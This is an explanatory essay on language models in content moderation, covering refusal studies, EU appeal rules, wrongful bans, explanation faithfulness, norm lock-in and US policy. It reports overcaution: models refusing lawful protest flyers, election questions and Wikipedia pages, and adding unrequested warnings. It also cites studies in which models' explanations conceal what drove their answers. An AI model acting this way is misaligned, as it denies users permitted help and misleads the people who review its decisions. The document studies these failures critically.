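### What might explain the gap?

The Board says it cannot determine the cause of the pattern. Models may have learned it from training text, or developers may have produced it through post-training or deliberate restrictions. The Board suspects that weaker patterns come from training text and more consistent ones from post-training, but it examined only the models' answers.

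Some results fit poorly with the idea that models simply copy national laws. Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, mainly because of Anthropic's two models. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against President Erdoğan, although Turkey enforces its laws against criticism. A model that had learned to avoid heated international disputes, or to avoid endangering protesters, would produce some of the same pattern. The Board hand-picked only ten places, which is too few to tell these explanations apart.

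The Board emphasizes that the requests came from Australia, where the flyers would be legal. But a model normally receives only the text of a request, so these models probably had no information about where anyone would use the flyer. The same request could come from someone planning a protest in Brisbane or in Bangkok. The test therefore shows that caution suited to Bangkok can harm free expression in Brisbane, even if the developers meant to protect users.

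The study also tested models through developer APIs, without the instructions and filters that consumer chatbots add. Companies have since released newer models. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust but had no role in the research, and the Board tested Meta's model the same way as the others.

### From refusals to warnings

Refusals are much rarer when people ask about controversial books. Yu and colleagues asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books. Half of the books had faced a formal complaint in an American school or library, and the others were similar titles with no such record. The models refused to answer 30 of the 40,800 times they were asked (0.07%), and 27 of those refusals concerned books that had faced a complaint.

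The models reacted to the challenged books mainly by adding warnings. Phrases such as "mature content" appeared in 45% of answers about challenged books and 33% of answers about the other books. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hedging phrases such as "it depends on" were also slightly more common in answers about challenged books.

The gap in warnings depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was largest, at 19 points, when the user requested a library catalogue note explaining why a book "has been challenged or restricted". A proper answer to that request has to mention the objections, so the gap partly measures whether the model followed instructions. The gap was 13.5 points when a parent asked whether a 14-year-old should read the book, which is better evidence of caution. There was no gap when the user asked directly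 for the most controversial or explicit scenes.

The researchers also argue that models exaggerate how sexual the challenged books are. Sexual content came up in 87.5% of answers about these books, although the researchers estimate that only about 65% of the books contain any. But it also came up in 44.5% of answers about the other books, only about 5% of which contain any. The gap between the two groups was therefore smaller in the answers than in the books. The software counted mentions by searching for keywords, so it may have included sentences saying that a book had no sexual content.

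The study's subtitle, *From Refusal to Warning*, describes a change over time, but all the answers date from February 2026. The researchers did not ask earlier models the same questions, so they inferred the change. They also tested only whether models would discuss books. A novelist who wants help writing a scene like one in *Beloved* might still get a refusal.

A warning restrains speech far less than a refusal, because the reader still gets the answer. Rhode Island's lists were also labels, but they worked as censorship because the police backed them. A chatbot's warning has no such force unless an official or a school acts on it.

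### Does European platform law cover chatbots?

The DSA fits refusals badly because it defines content moderation as action against material that users provide, whereas a chatbot that refuses is withholding text it would have written itself. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues conclude in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* that the law's coverage depended on how a company offered its chatbot. Microsoft built Copilot into Bing, which the European Commission had designated as a very large search engine, so Microsoft had to assess and reduce the risks that Copilot posed to elections and public debate. Google's Gemini had its own web address, so it was arguable whether the law covered it, though in March 2024 the Commission asked Google about election risks from generative AI. The EU's AI Act covers language models but does not deal with content moderation or freedom of expression.

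Even for Copilot, the duties that Stanusch and colleagues describe concern risks to society as a whole. They would not obviously entitle a user to an explanation of why Copilot refused a particular request.

The researchers also measured how often chatbots refused to discuss the 2024 European and American elections. They put 100 questions to Copilot in ten languages, twice each. On the European election, Copilot refused 93% of the questions in English but only 23% in Greek. In a smaller test, Gemini refused 98% of election questions, while ChatGPT refused very few. When the researchers repeated part of the Copilot test three months later, its refusal rate in English had fallen from 90% to 30%. They knew of no explanation from Microsoft.

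They wanted Copilot to refuse more consistently, because chatbots had given voters false information and helped to write propaganda. ChatGPT, for example, wrongly said that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory. The Oversight Board, by contrast, treats refusals to write political material as a threat to free expression. The two views are partly compatible, since a wrong answer about voting rules, unlike a rude poem about a president, can cause someone to lose their vote. But a filter that blocks every election question also blocks the accurate answers.

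### What does a refusal cost the user?

Users whom a chatbot refuses can still write the flyer themselves, or ask Gemini 3 Flash or Grok 4 Fast, which wrote every flyer and poem in the Board's test. The chatbot is therefore more like a printer who turns down a job than a censor who forbids the printing. This comparison works well for people who write easily and know that models differ. It works less well when an employer has chosen the model, or when a product does not disclose which model it uses. Asking the same model again may not help either. Llama 4 Maverick refused to write a flyer about Xi in all five attempts, but wrote one about Trump in all five.

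Companies can also reply that nobody has to write something they don't want to. A speechwriter may turn down a politician, and a law forcing a company to produce satire about a king might violate the company's own rights, if courts treat a chatbot's output as the company's speech. This argument supports a right to refuse, but it does not excuse a company for telling users it follows a rule that it does not apply. If a government used orders or threats to make a company refuse, the case would look much more like *Bantam Books*, and users might have a claim against the officials.

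Some refusals prevent harm, and a company has good reason not to let its model write a call to kill an official. Protest flyers are different, because much of the danger falls on the person asking, who may be a far better judge of the local risks than the model. The book study suggests that models can give a warning and still answer. A chatbot could write the flyer criticizing Thailand's king and add that handing it out in Thailand may lead to prison. Users in Brisbane and Bangkok would then both get the flyer, and the one in Bangkok would know the risk before printing it.

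## Can a person appeal against a model's decision?

When a chatbot refuses a user's request, the user has nobody to appeal to. Users of a platform are in a better position because if a model removes a photographer's post, such as "Shot three herons before breakfast," the platform can restore it.

Before appealing, the photographer has to find out about the decision. A missing post is fairly easy to notice, but a post that the platform has only left out of its recommendations looks normal to its author. Software can send a notice with every decision, so automation doesn't prevent platforms from notifying people.

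The notice has to give a reason that the photographer can dispute. "Your post broke our rules" gives them nothing to answer, but if the notice says that the platform took "shot" to mean killing the birds, one picture would settle the matter. A language model can write a notice this specific.

An appeal requires someone to review the decision again, with a real chance of reaching a different answer. Running the same model again on the same prompt usually gives the same verdict. If a moderation model changed its answers as rarely as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when given the same judgments again, rerunning it would restore about 6 of every 100 wrongly removed posts, and only by chance. A reviewer who is right nine times in ten would restore 90 of them.

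The appeal also has to be decided while people are still interested in the post about herons, which favours having software review it. If the model has misread "shot" once, it has probably misread it in other photographers' posts, so a successful appeal should lead the platform to look for those too.

### What European law requires

Under Article 17 of the DSA, a platform that removes or demotes a post, stops payments for it or suspends an account must send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the law or term of service it applied, and how the user can challenge the decision. The platform must also disclose any automation it used to find the post or decide what to do with it. It does not have to name the model, reveal its score or show the prompt, so the photographer would learn that software was involved, but perhaps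 not whether it was a word list or a language model.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint shows that the post broke no rule, the platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay". Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means", according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. A model may therefore remove a post by itself, but staff must be involved in rejecting a complaint. The wording is loose enough that an employee who approves a model's answers every few seconds is arguably supervising them. Small companies are exempt, and the article sets no deadline in days.

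Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, whether or not they have complained to the platform first. The body should normally decide within 90 days. The platform has to engage in good faith, but the decision does not bind it. Users can still go to court.

Article 12 is less well known but is relevant to complaints about chatbots. It requires online services to give users a way to contact them that does "not solely rely on automated tools" (text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*).

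In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally concluded that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta's appeals did not appear to let users add explanations or supporting evidence, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied breaking the law. The complaint matters more as models take over reviews, because a model that receives no new information is unlikely to change its answer.

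### How often platforms reverse themselves

Users have challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the largest platforms' own reports, counts 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome. The table compares these figures with those for outside dispute bodies, including figures from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

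| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Decisions reviewed | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Since the DSA took effect, to February 2026 | 165 million | 30% |
| Platforms | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Outside bodies | January to June 2025 | More than 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Outside bodies | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |

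The 85% figure for all outside bodies is probably misleading. Appeals Centre Europe may rule for the user by default, without judging the post, if a platform does not supply the disputed content within 30 days. It did so 7,378 times, in 72% of its decisions. Counting those defaults, it ruled for users 88% of the time, so the 85% probably also comes largely from cases where nobody examined the content. The 59% is more informative, although it includes complaints that a platform had wrongly left something up. In the nearly 600 cases where Appeals Centre Europe reviewed a removed post, it overruled the platform 52% of the time.

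Reversal rates also differ greatly between companies. TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions that users complained about, YouTube roughly 10%, and the shopping site SHEIN 94%. A high rate can come from careless first decisions or generous reviewers, and the reports don't identify the cause. They also don't separate decisions by language models from those by people or older software, so they cannot show whether appeals against models succeed more often.

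Winning before an outside body may not help much. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, takes 65 days on average. After three civil-society groups complained about hate speech that platforms had left up, it sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions but knew of only a handful that had been carried out. Some users do get results. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude. The photo followed Meta's rules because the photographer had blurred the nipples, and Meta restored it in March 2026.

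### The people who never appeal

These percentages cover only decisions that somebody disputed, and most people never dispute one. They therefore don't show that platforms get 30% or 40% of all their decisions wrong.

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*, and it decided 15.4 million complaints. If all the complaints concerned removals, users disputed about 14% of them. Let $a$ be the share of removals that users dispute and $v$ the share of those disputes that they win. Even if reviewers never make a mistake, the share of all removals that are wrong, $e$, could be anywhere in the range

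$$av \leq e \leq av + (1-a)$$

For TikTok, that range runs from 6%, if everyone who didn't appeal had broken a rule, to 93%, if none of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but appeals alone can't narrow the range. To do that, a platform would have to check a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed.

People have understandable reasons not to appeal. An answer may come too late to matter. Someone whose two-word joke was removed may not want to write a paragraph defending it, and someone who has already lost an appeal may expect to lose again. People who complain also risk a penalty, because Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to stop processing complaints, for a time, from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that YouTube imposed 1.5 million such suspensions in half a year, while deciding about 7 million complaints.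 Many of the suspended users may have been spammers, but YouTube also reversed the smallest share of decisions among the large services listed, so an honest user there has less reason to appeal.

When people don't appeal wrongful removals, a platform's appeal records can also hide unequal treatment or suggest it where there is none. Suppose a model wrongly removes 1,000 posts from each of two communities, and the first appeals 200 removals while the second appeals 50. If every appeal succeeds, the records will show four times as many errors against the first community, though the model made the same number against each. Meta trains its models partly on past appeal decisions, so the community that appeals less would also supply fewer corrections.

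### Accounts banned by mistake

A wrongful ban harms a user much more than the loss of a single post. Account suspensions quickly became the most common kind of dispute at Appeals Centre Europe after it began accepting them in June 2025. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests, of which over 5,000 fell within its remit. It could review fewer than 150 because platforms rarely supplied the post that had led to the ban. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases.

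When the body did review a suspension, it overruled the platform only about 35% of the time. Many people who complain about a ban may have broken the rules, though 150 cases are a small and possibly unusual sample. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act* notes that the body is certified as independent but started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board.

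The Oversight Board received more than 750 usable comments when it considered its first account ban, in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Many commenters said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said they had received no explanation or had lost an appeal within moments. The Board acknowledges that these reports are anecdotal, and people whom Meta had rightly banned also had reasons to write in.

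Camille Hanson and her husband, who run an English-teaching business from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta marked their accounts for deletion in March 2026 over alleged fraud. A week later, Meta rejected their appeal and told them, "You cannot request another review of this decision," as Constantin recounts from a New York Times investigation. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened.

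In September, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile. Meta closed her appeal within minutes and never told her which rule she had broken, and only chatbots answered her, according to *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post that draws on Canadian news reports.

Meta told the Times that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about, and repeated its claim that the new models make fewer mistakes than people. If that is true of the five accounts, their bans are not evidence against language models. But Meta did not address the complaint about appeals in its reply. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking the company to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. In March 2026 Meta said that people would keep deciding appeals against disabled accounts, but Constantin describes its plan that month as including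 AI handling of appeals. Ault got an answer within minutes, which suggests but doesn't prove that no person considered the case.

The Oversight Board accepts that AI can improve reviews, but says an appeal is not effective if it sends "the same decision through the same automated process". It wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing, and it wants people to review borderline cases, especially where one violation is enough for a ban. In the case it reviewed, the Board upheld the ban because the user had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The journalist had also struggled to reach anyone at Meta, which acted only after she complained to employees she knew. The Board has no power to hear appeals from the other people who have lost their accounts.

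Well-known users get faster help. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, during a national day of action. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that the account was visible again after about 90 minutes. Meta first blamed unusually frequent activity. The next day, with the account already restored, it said its security systems had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles and posts.

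In Brazil, an electoral court ordered Meta to treat the two presidential candidates equally or pay about $98,000 a day. Meta then promised the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. This shows that quick human review is possible for a few important accounts, but not that Meta could provide it for everyone.

Americans have no comparable legal right to a reason or an appeal. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what they remove, and the First Amendment may also protect them. The Texas law in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court neither upheld nor struck down, also required large platforms to explain removals and hear appeals. An American can use whatever appeal the company offers and ask the Oversight Board to review the removal of a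 single post. The Hansons could take their ban to a European dispute body, but Rodney could not. Based on the record so far, though, Meta would probably not send that body the content it needed to judge the case.

### The Colombian police cartoon

Even a fair appeal may correct only one instance of a mistake. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with a caption that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Facebook removed it 16 months later, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

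Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules. Software converts each image into a string of data, compares it with pictures on the platform and can remove any match automatically. A reviewer had mistakenly put the cartoon into a bank for criminal organizations, even though two reviewers were supposed to agree before an image was added. The software then removed every copy it found.

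Of the 215 people who appealed, 210 won. The user whose case reached the Board was one of the five who lost. A human reviewer at Meta upheld the software's decision but found that the cartoon broke a different rule, the one on violence and incitement. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

The 210 successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the cartoon was still in the bank. Meta took it out and restored the remaining posts only after the Board chose the case. Meta did not allow the Board to publish the total number of posts removed, so outsiders can't tell how many people had their posts removed and didn't appeal.

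The Oversight Board recommended that Meta reconsider an image after frequent successful appeals and limit how long a mistaken entry stays in a bank. Meta reported in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was testing a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeals to find such mistakes.

A language model makes this kind of correction harder in one way. Meta could delete the cartoon's entry and know that the software would stop removing the cartoon. If a model misclassifies a satirical caption, there is no entry to delete. The platform can add a sentence to the prompt or retrain the model, but either change may have unintended effects on other posts. The platform would also have to decide which past posts were similar enough to reconsider. A model could help find them, since it can recognize the same joke in different words. The platform could also test a new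 prompt on posts already restored on appeal.

### Is the explanation the real reason?

A word-list filter can show which word it matched. When a language model explains a removal, it generates more text, and Wisniak warns that this text may misrepresent both the model's decision and the policy behind it.

Researchers test such explanations by adding something that influences a model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A, but gave other reasons for the answer in their explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions for models that write out their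 reasoning before answering. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned doing so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Neither experiment concerned moderation, and newer models may do better. But Liu and colleagues, as well as Chance and Chang, found mismatches between verdicts and explanations in moderation, which are consistent with the results of both experiments.

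People also invent reasons for decisions they have already made, and a moderator who picks a rule from a menu may not know what prompted the choice. One could argue that an appeal needs only a justification that someone can check. If the stated reason for flagging a post is that it contains a threat, a reviewer can look for the threat, whatever actually caused the flag. That is a good reason to use the explanation when reviewing a single post.

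A false explanation is less useful to a user who wants to keep their next post from being removed, and it can hide that the model reacted to someone's dialect. Suppose a model gave a photographer's post about a heron a score of 0.7, above the removal threshold of 0.5, and the notice gave the word "shot" as the reason. The platform could replace the word with "photographed" and run the model again. If the score falls to 0.1, the word mattered. If it falls only to 0.65, something else caused most of the score, perhaps the photographer's blank profile, and changing the word would not have saved the post. Platforms could run this sort of test before sending a notice, which would take another run or two of the model.

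### What models could add to appeals

The best case for using language models in appeals starts with the poor quality of many existing appeals processes. A user who gets a one-line explanation and no way to reply would be better off with a model that read their response. Wisniak suggests that a model could point to the moments in an hour-long video that may break a rule, so that the user could cut or defend them. It could also answer immediately, sort complaints and pass the difficult ones to people. Wisniak would not let it make the substantive decisions, because automated appeals against automated decisions could become a loop.

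In 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that helps users see why the company removed a post, what appeals are available and what happens next. Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, credits Meta for the assistant in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, but argues that users also need a fair appeal. An assistant with access to accounts also creates a new risk. In May, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Constantin.

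A platform could let a model grant appeals but not reject them. If the photographer wrote "I meant with a camera" and attached the picture, the model could restore the post within seconds. A person would consider any appeal the model did not grant. Some people would lie to get harmful posts back, so the platform would need to exclude serious threats from automatic restoration and check a sample of the restored posts. Article 20 would still require staff to supervise the model's decisions, even those in the user's favour.

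Human review of the remaining appeals need not be very expensive. The largest platforms reported deciding 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. Reviewing all of them for one minute each would have taken about 755,000 hours, or roughly 840 people working full time. At five minutes each, the platforms would have needed about 4,200 people in total. They would also need reviewers who know each language, and cases such as hacked accounts take much longer than five minutes.

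## Could a model's norms become hard to change?

A successful appeal restores a post, but it may leave the norm behind the removal in place. This matters most when a community is changing what a word means. In the 1980s "queer" was mostly an insult. Activists then adopted it for themselves, and universities now teach queer studies. Suppose language models had been moderating the activists' writing at the time. Critics of automated moderation would expect something like this:

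1. The model has learned from older text, in which "queer" is usually an insult.
2. It removes the activists' posts as hateful.
3. Some activists choose another word so that their posts stay up.
4. Developers train the next model on the text that remains and on the first model's verdicts, so it learns the old meaning again.
5. Most services use the same few models, so the activists have few other places to use the word.

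Norm entrenchment is the process by which norms built into a widely used system become harder for a society to change. There is good evidence for some parts of this process, but others are mostly conjecture.

### Old text and missing text

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warned of "value-lock", in which technology that relies on language models preserves older, less inclusive ways of understanding people. They argued that social movements deliberately change language, and that a model trained on a fixed body of text will miss the change. They gave the example of Wikipedia during the growth of Black Lives Matter, when editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and wrote or updated articles about earlier incidents.

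A model trained after those edits would have learned from a fuller record than one trained before them. The danger is greater for movements that get little coverage, because even a new model's training data may contain hardly any text about them.

Developers also discard text before training. One large collection of web pages left out every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. The list included "twink", gay slang for a young man, so the filter probably removed many harmless pages by gay writers. Bender and colleagues point out that models cannot learn reclaimed uses of slurs from discarded pages.

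Their paper shows that training text has gaps, but it does not measure whether the gaps make a model enforce old norms. The audits of reclaimed slurs found that moderation systems flagged friendly uses, but dated text may not be the main reason, since Black Americans were using the n-word among themselves long before these systems existed. Labellers' judgments and missing context could explain the errors equally well.

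The paper's view of retraining is also dated, because developers now have frequent opportunities to revise a model's norms. The paper said in 2021 that even large companies probably could not afford to retrain models often enough to keep up with changes in language. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 by the following year, although a new version does not always involve new pretraining.

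### Do people change how they speak?

People whose posts keep disappearing have a reason to write differently, but they don't necessarily adopt the filter's norms when they avoid it. TikTok users, for example, began writing "unalive" for "kill", which added a new word to the language.

Most of the evidence that language models influence people comes from outside moderation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which models affected people's opinions while helping them write, answering their searches or chatting with them. It also cites a 2024 study by Yakura and others that found that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used "delve" and other words typical of ChatGPT more often after its release. These studies make it plausible that speakers would adapt to a moderation model, but they did not test it, and giving up a contested word under pressure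 is very different from picking up a harmless one from a chatbot.

### What the next model learns

Moderation decisions affect how later models are trained. Developers have used Perspective's scores to filter training text, and Meta trains its moderation models partly on past decisions. In *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) say that future models will increasingly learn from text generated by earlier models, which could worsen existing biases. Their paper is a legal review and does not measure this effect.

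This feedback may not always preserve the old norm. Suppose people post a slur 1,000 times, 600 in a friendly sense and 400 as abuse. A model removes 40% of the friendly posts and 80% of the abusive ones. That leaves 360 friendly posts and 80 abusive ones, so the friendly share rises from 60% to 82%. A later model that learned from the remaining text would be trained on a larger share of friendly uses than the first model was.

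The verdicts would have the opposite effect. They mark 240 friendly posts as hateful, and a later model trained on them would probably repeat the mistake. The verdicts can therefore entrench a norm whenever a model makes mistakes and its developer doesn't correct them. For the remaining text to do so, something more has to happen, such as the model removing friendly uses at a higher rate than abusive ones, or removing so many posts that the friendly use becomes rare. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to follow particular words through several generations of a model.

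### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues studied the whole loop between people and models. They argue that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from those users. The population could eventually settle on a false belief that new evidence can't easily dislodge.

Their mathematical model has one AI and $N-1$ people, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and reports a current belief to the AI, which combines the reports and sends back the result. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. If the AI gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$ and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$, the group never settles on the true value when

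$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left side is the factor by which old evidence is multiplied each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. The old evidence fades if this factor is below 1, but above 1 it grows faster than new measurements can correct it. With 100 people, it grows if both weights are just over 0.1, so this can happen even when nobody trusts the AI very much.

The proof depends on people never noticing the echo and never talking to one another. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking works against lock-in. Their mathematical model also concerns a quantity with a true value, but whether a word is offensive depends partly on what people think of it, so a society can't be wrong about it in quite the same way. Double counting could still make a passing opinion look like a settled consensus.

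The researchers next ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played a trusted expert that read and summarized everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group moved close to one extreme. This shows that the process can happen among copies of a language model instructed to consult an authority. Real people may be more stubborn, and they encounter new evidence, which the simulated people did not.

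The real-world evidence comes from 837,989 conversations that about 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. If updated models were feeding users' own ideas back to them, the variety of ideas in users' messages should have declined faster after each update. On moral, political and religious subjects, the trend turned downward after all three updates that the researchers could test. Over the whole year, however, messages to GPT-4 on these subjects became less varied while messages to GPT-3.5 became more varied. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures showed less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

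Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. An update might have changed what people use a chatbot for. The study also measured the range of ideas in messages to a chatbot, which doesn't show that norms about acceptable speech have become harder to change.

### Four platforms and one model

A mistaken norm does more damage if the same model applies it everywhere. Suppose that four platforms each wrongly block a speaker with a probability of 5%. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four block the same speaker is

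$$0.05^4 = 0.00000625$$

or about 6 in a million. If all four use one model with the same policy and threshold, they make the same mistakes, and the chance is 5 in 100. The table shows what this would mean for a million speakers.

| System | Blocked by at least one platform | Blocked by all four |
|---|---|---|
| Four systems with independent errors | 185,494 | 6 |
| Four separate systems that tend to misjudge the same people | About 148,500 | About 1,050 |
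| One shared model | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The platforms make 200,000 wrongful blocks in every row. When they share a model, fewer people are wrongly blocked, but those people have no other platform to use.

The middle row is probably more realistic for separate systems than the first. It assumes that a tenth of speakers, perhaps because of their dialect, face a 32% risk of being wrongly blocked on each platform, while everyone else faces a 2% risk. Separate systems can wrongly block some people on all four platforms, though far fewer than a shared model would. A shared model might be more accurate, however. If it wrongly blocked only 1% of speakers, the total number of wrongful blocks would fall from 200,000 to 40,000, but 10,000 people would still lose access to all four platforms.

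Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied a different harm that can arise when many institutions rely on one system. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, and the firm that chooses second takes the best remaining candidate. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people on average if they both used their own evaluators. This can happen because a second, independent ranking adds information. When both firms use the algorithm, the second firm hires the algorithm's next choice, even if its own evaluator would have found someone better.

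This theorem does not transfer directly to moderation, because two firms can't hire the same candidate but any number of platforms can publish the same speaker. Kleinberg and Raghavan only briefly mention a more relevant concern, that a shared algorithm could lock particular applicants out of a whole market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. But overall welfare can be high even when every firm rejects the same few applicants.

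It is unclear how close online speech is to being judged by one shared model. A few developers supply many services. Kuenzler and Schmid recommend competition policy because European rules cover how companies build models and what the models produce, but not the market. But Meta has its own model, and the leading models don't all have the same norms. Dai and colleagues found little overlap in what different models refused to repeat. DeepSeek refused 31% of Wikipedia pages on topics that China censors, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Small services that rent the same model and use similar prompts are probably closer to the last row of the table than the largest platforms are.

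### How quickly can a norm change?

The main argument against the worry about entrenchment is that software is easier to change than people. A platform can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon and apply the new rule to every post that evening. To change the habits of thousands of human moderators, it would have to retrain them and check whether they had understood.

Human institutions also preserve old norms. Maryland was still censoring films in 1965, when few other states did. The crowdworkers who labelled tweets passed on their own norms about dialect to classifiers.

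These are good reasons to doubt that models are uniquely rigid. But a new prompt doesn't always change a model's decisions, as Barreto and colleagues found with Llama 3.1. Human moderators also disagree with one another, which can help a norm change. If one moderator in five accepts a new use of a word, some posts that use it that way stay up and other people see them. A single model that rejects the new use may remove nearly all such posts.

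The opposite danger is that a model's norms will change suddenly and without notice. The best evidence of this is an October 2025 monitoring study by Dai and colleagues. Between 18 August and 1 September, the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and OpenAI's separate moderation tool showed no such increase.

In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. GPT-5's increase came from just two pages, so the researchers checked whether chance might explain such changes. They asked GPT-4.1 another 100 times to repeat Wikipedia's main article on abortion. It openly refused 88 times and evaded the other 12. It never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times out of 100, even though it had repeated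 that page in the regular test, so a single test can miss a restriction that affects most requests.

The researchers conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased. Texas legislators passed a bill on 3 September allowing people to sue distributors of abortion pills, but the researchers can only speculate about a connection. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason for about 70% of its refusals, so some changes may have had more to do with long documents than with politics.

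Three months of data can't show whether norms become entrenched over decades, but they show that a norm can change even when users have no control over it. An American looking for information about abortion could not have prevented the change in September or known that it was coming.

### Who can change a model's norms?

Developers can change a model's norms, and so can anyone with enough influence over the developers. If most services depend on a few companies, a government only has to persuade or frighten those few. Since 2025 the US government has tried to influence models through its purchasing and through consumer law.

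*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump's examples include an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and didn't fix the problem, the vendor must pay the cost of taking the model out of service.

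The order's definition of neutrality is itself political. It describes DEI as a destructive ideology and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among its concepts. Officials might disagree about whether a model that summarized sociological research on systemic racism was being accurate or ideological. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's instructions for carrying out the order, repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI", which may give agencies a little more room to interpret it.

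Much of the policy concerns disclosure. Vendors must provide their usage policies, basic documentation about the model and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency may also ask for the model's standing instructions, the kinds of output its filters block, and any changes the vendor made to satisfy another government. Most platforms and users can't find out this much. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on including the principles in its contracts.

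A government has a strong claim to choose the tools its own staff use, and Trump acknowledged in the order that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models on the private market. A vendor could meet the terms by giving federal customers a separate version. If maintaining two versions cost too much, the vendor might apply the government's preferences to the model everyone uses. The budget office's instructions expire in December 2027 unless its director extends them, so this pressure could end or change direction.

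The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, went further in its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In its July announcement, the FTC argued that consumers expect AI systems to be accurate and objective, so a company may be deceiving them if it distorts answers to serve an undisclosed ideological goal. This argument applies to models sold to the public. The FTC also argued that federal law would override conflicting state laws, and said that Colorado was apparently forcing companies to alter their models' output to advance the state's ideology.

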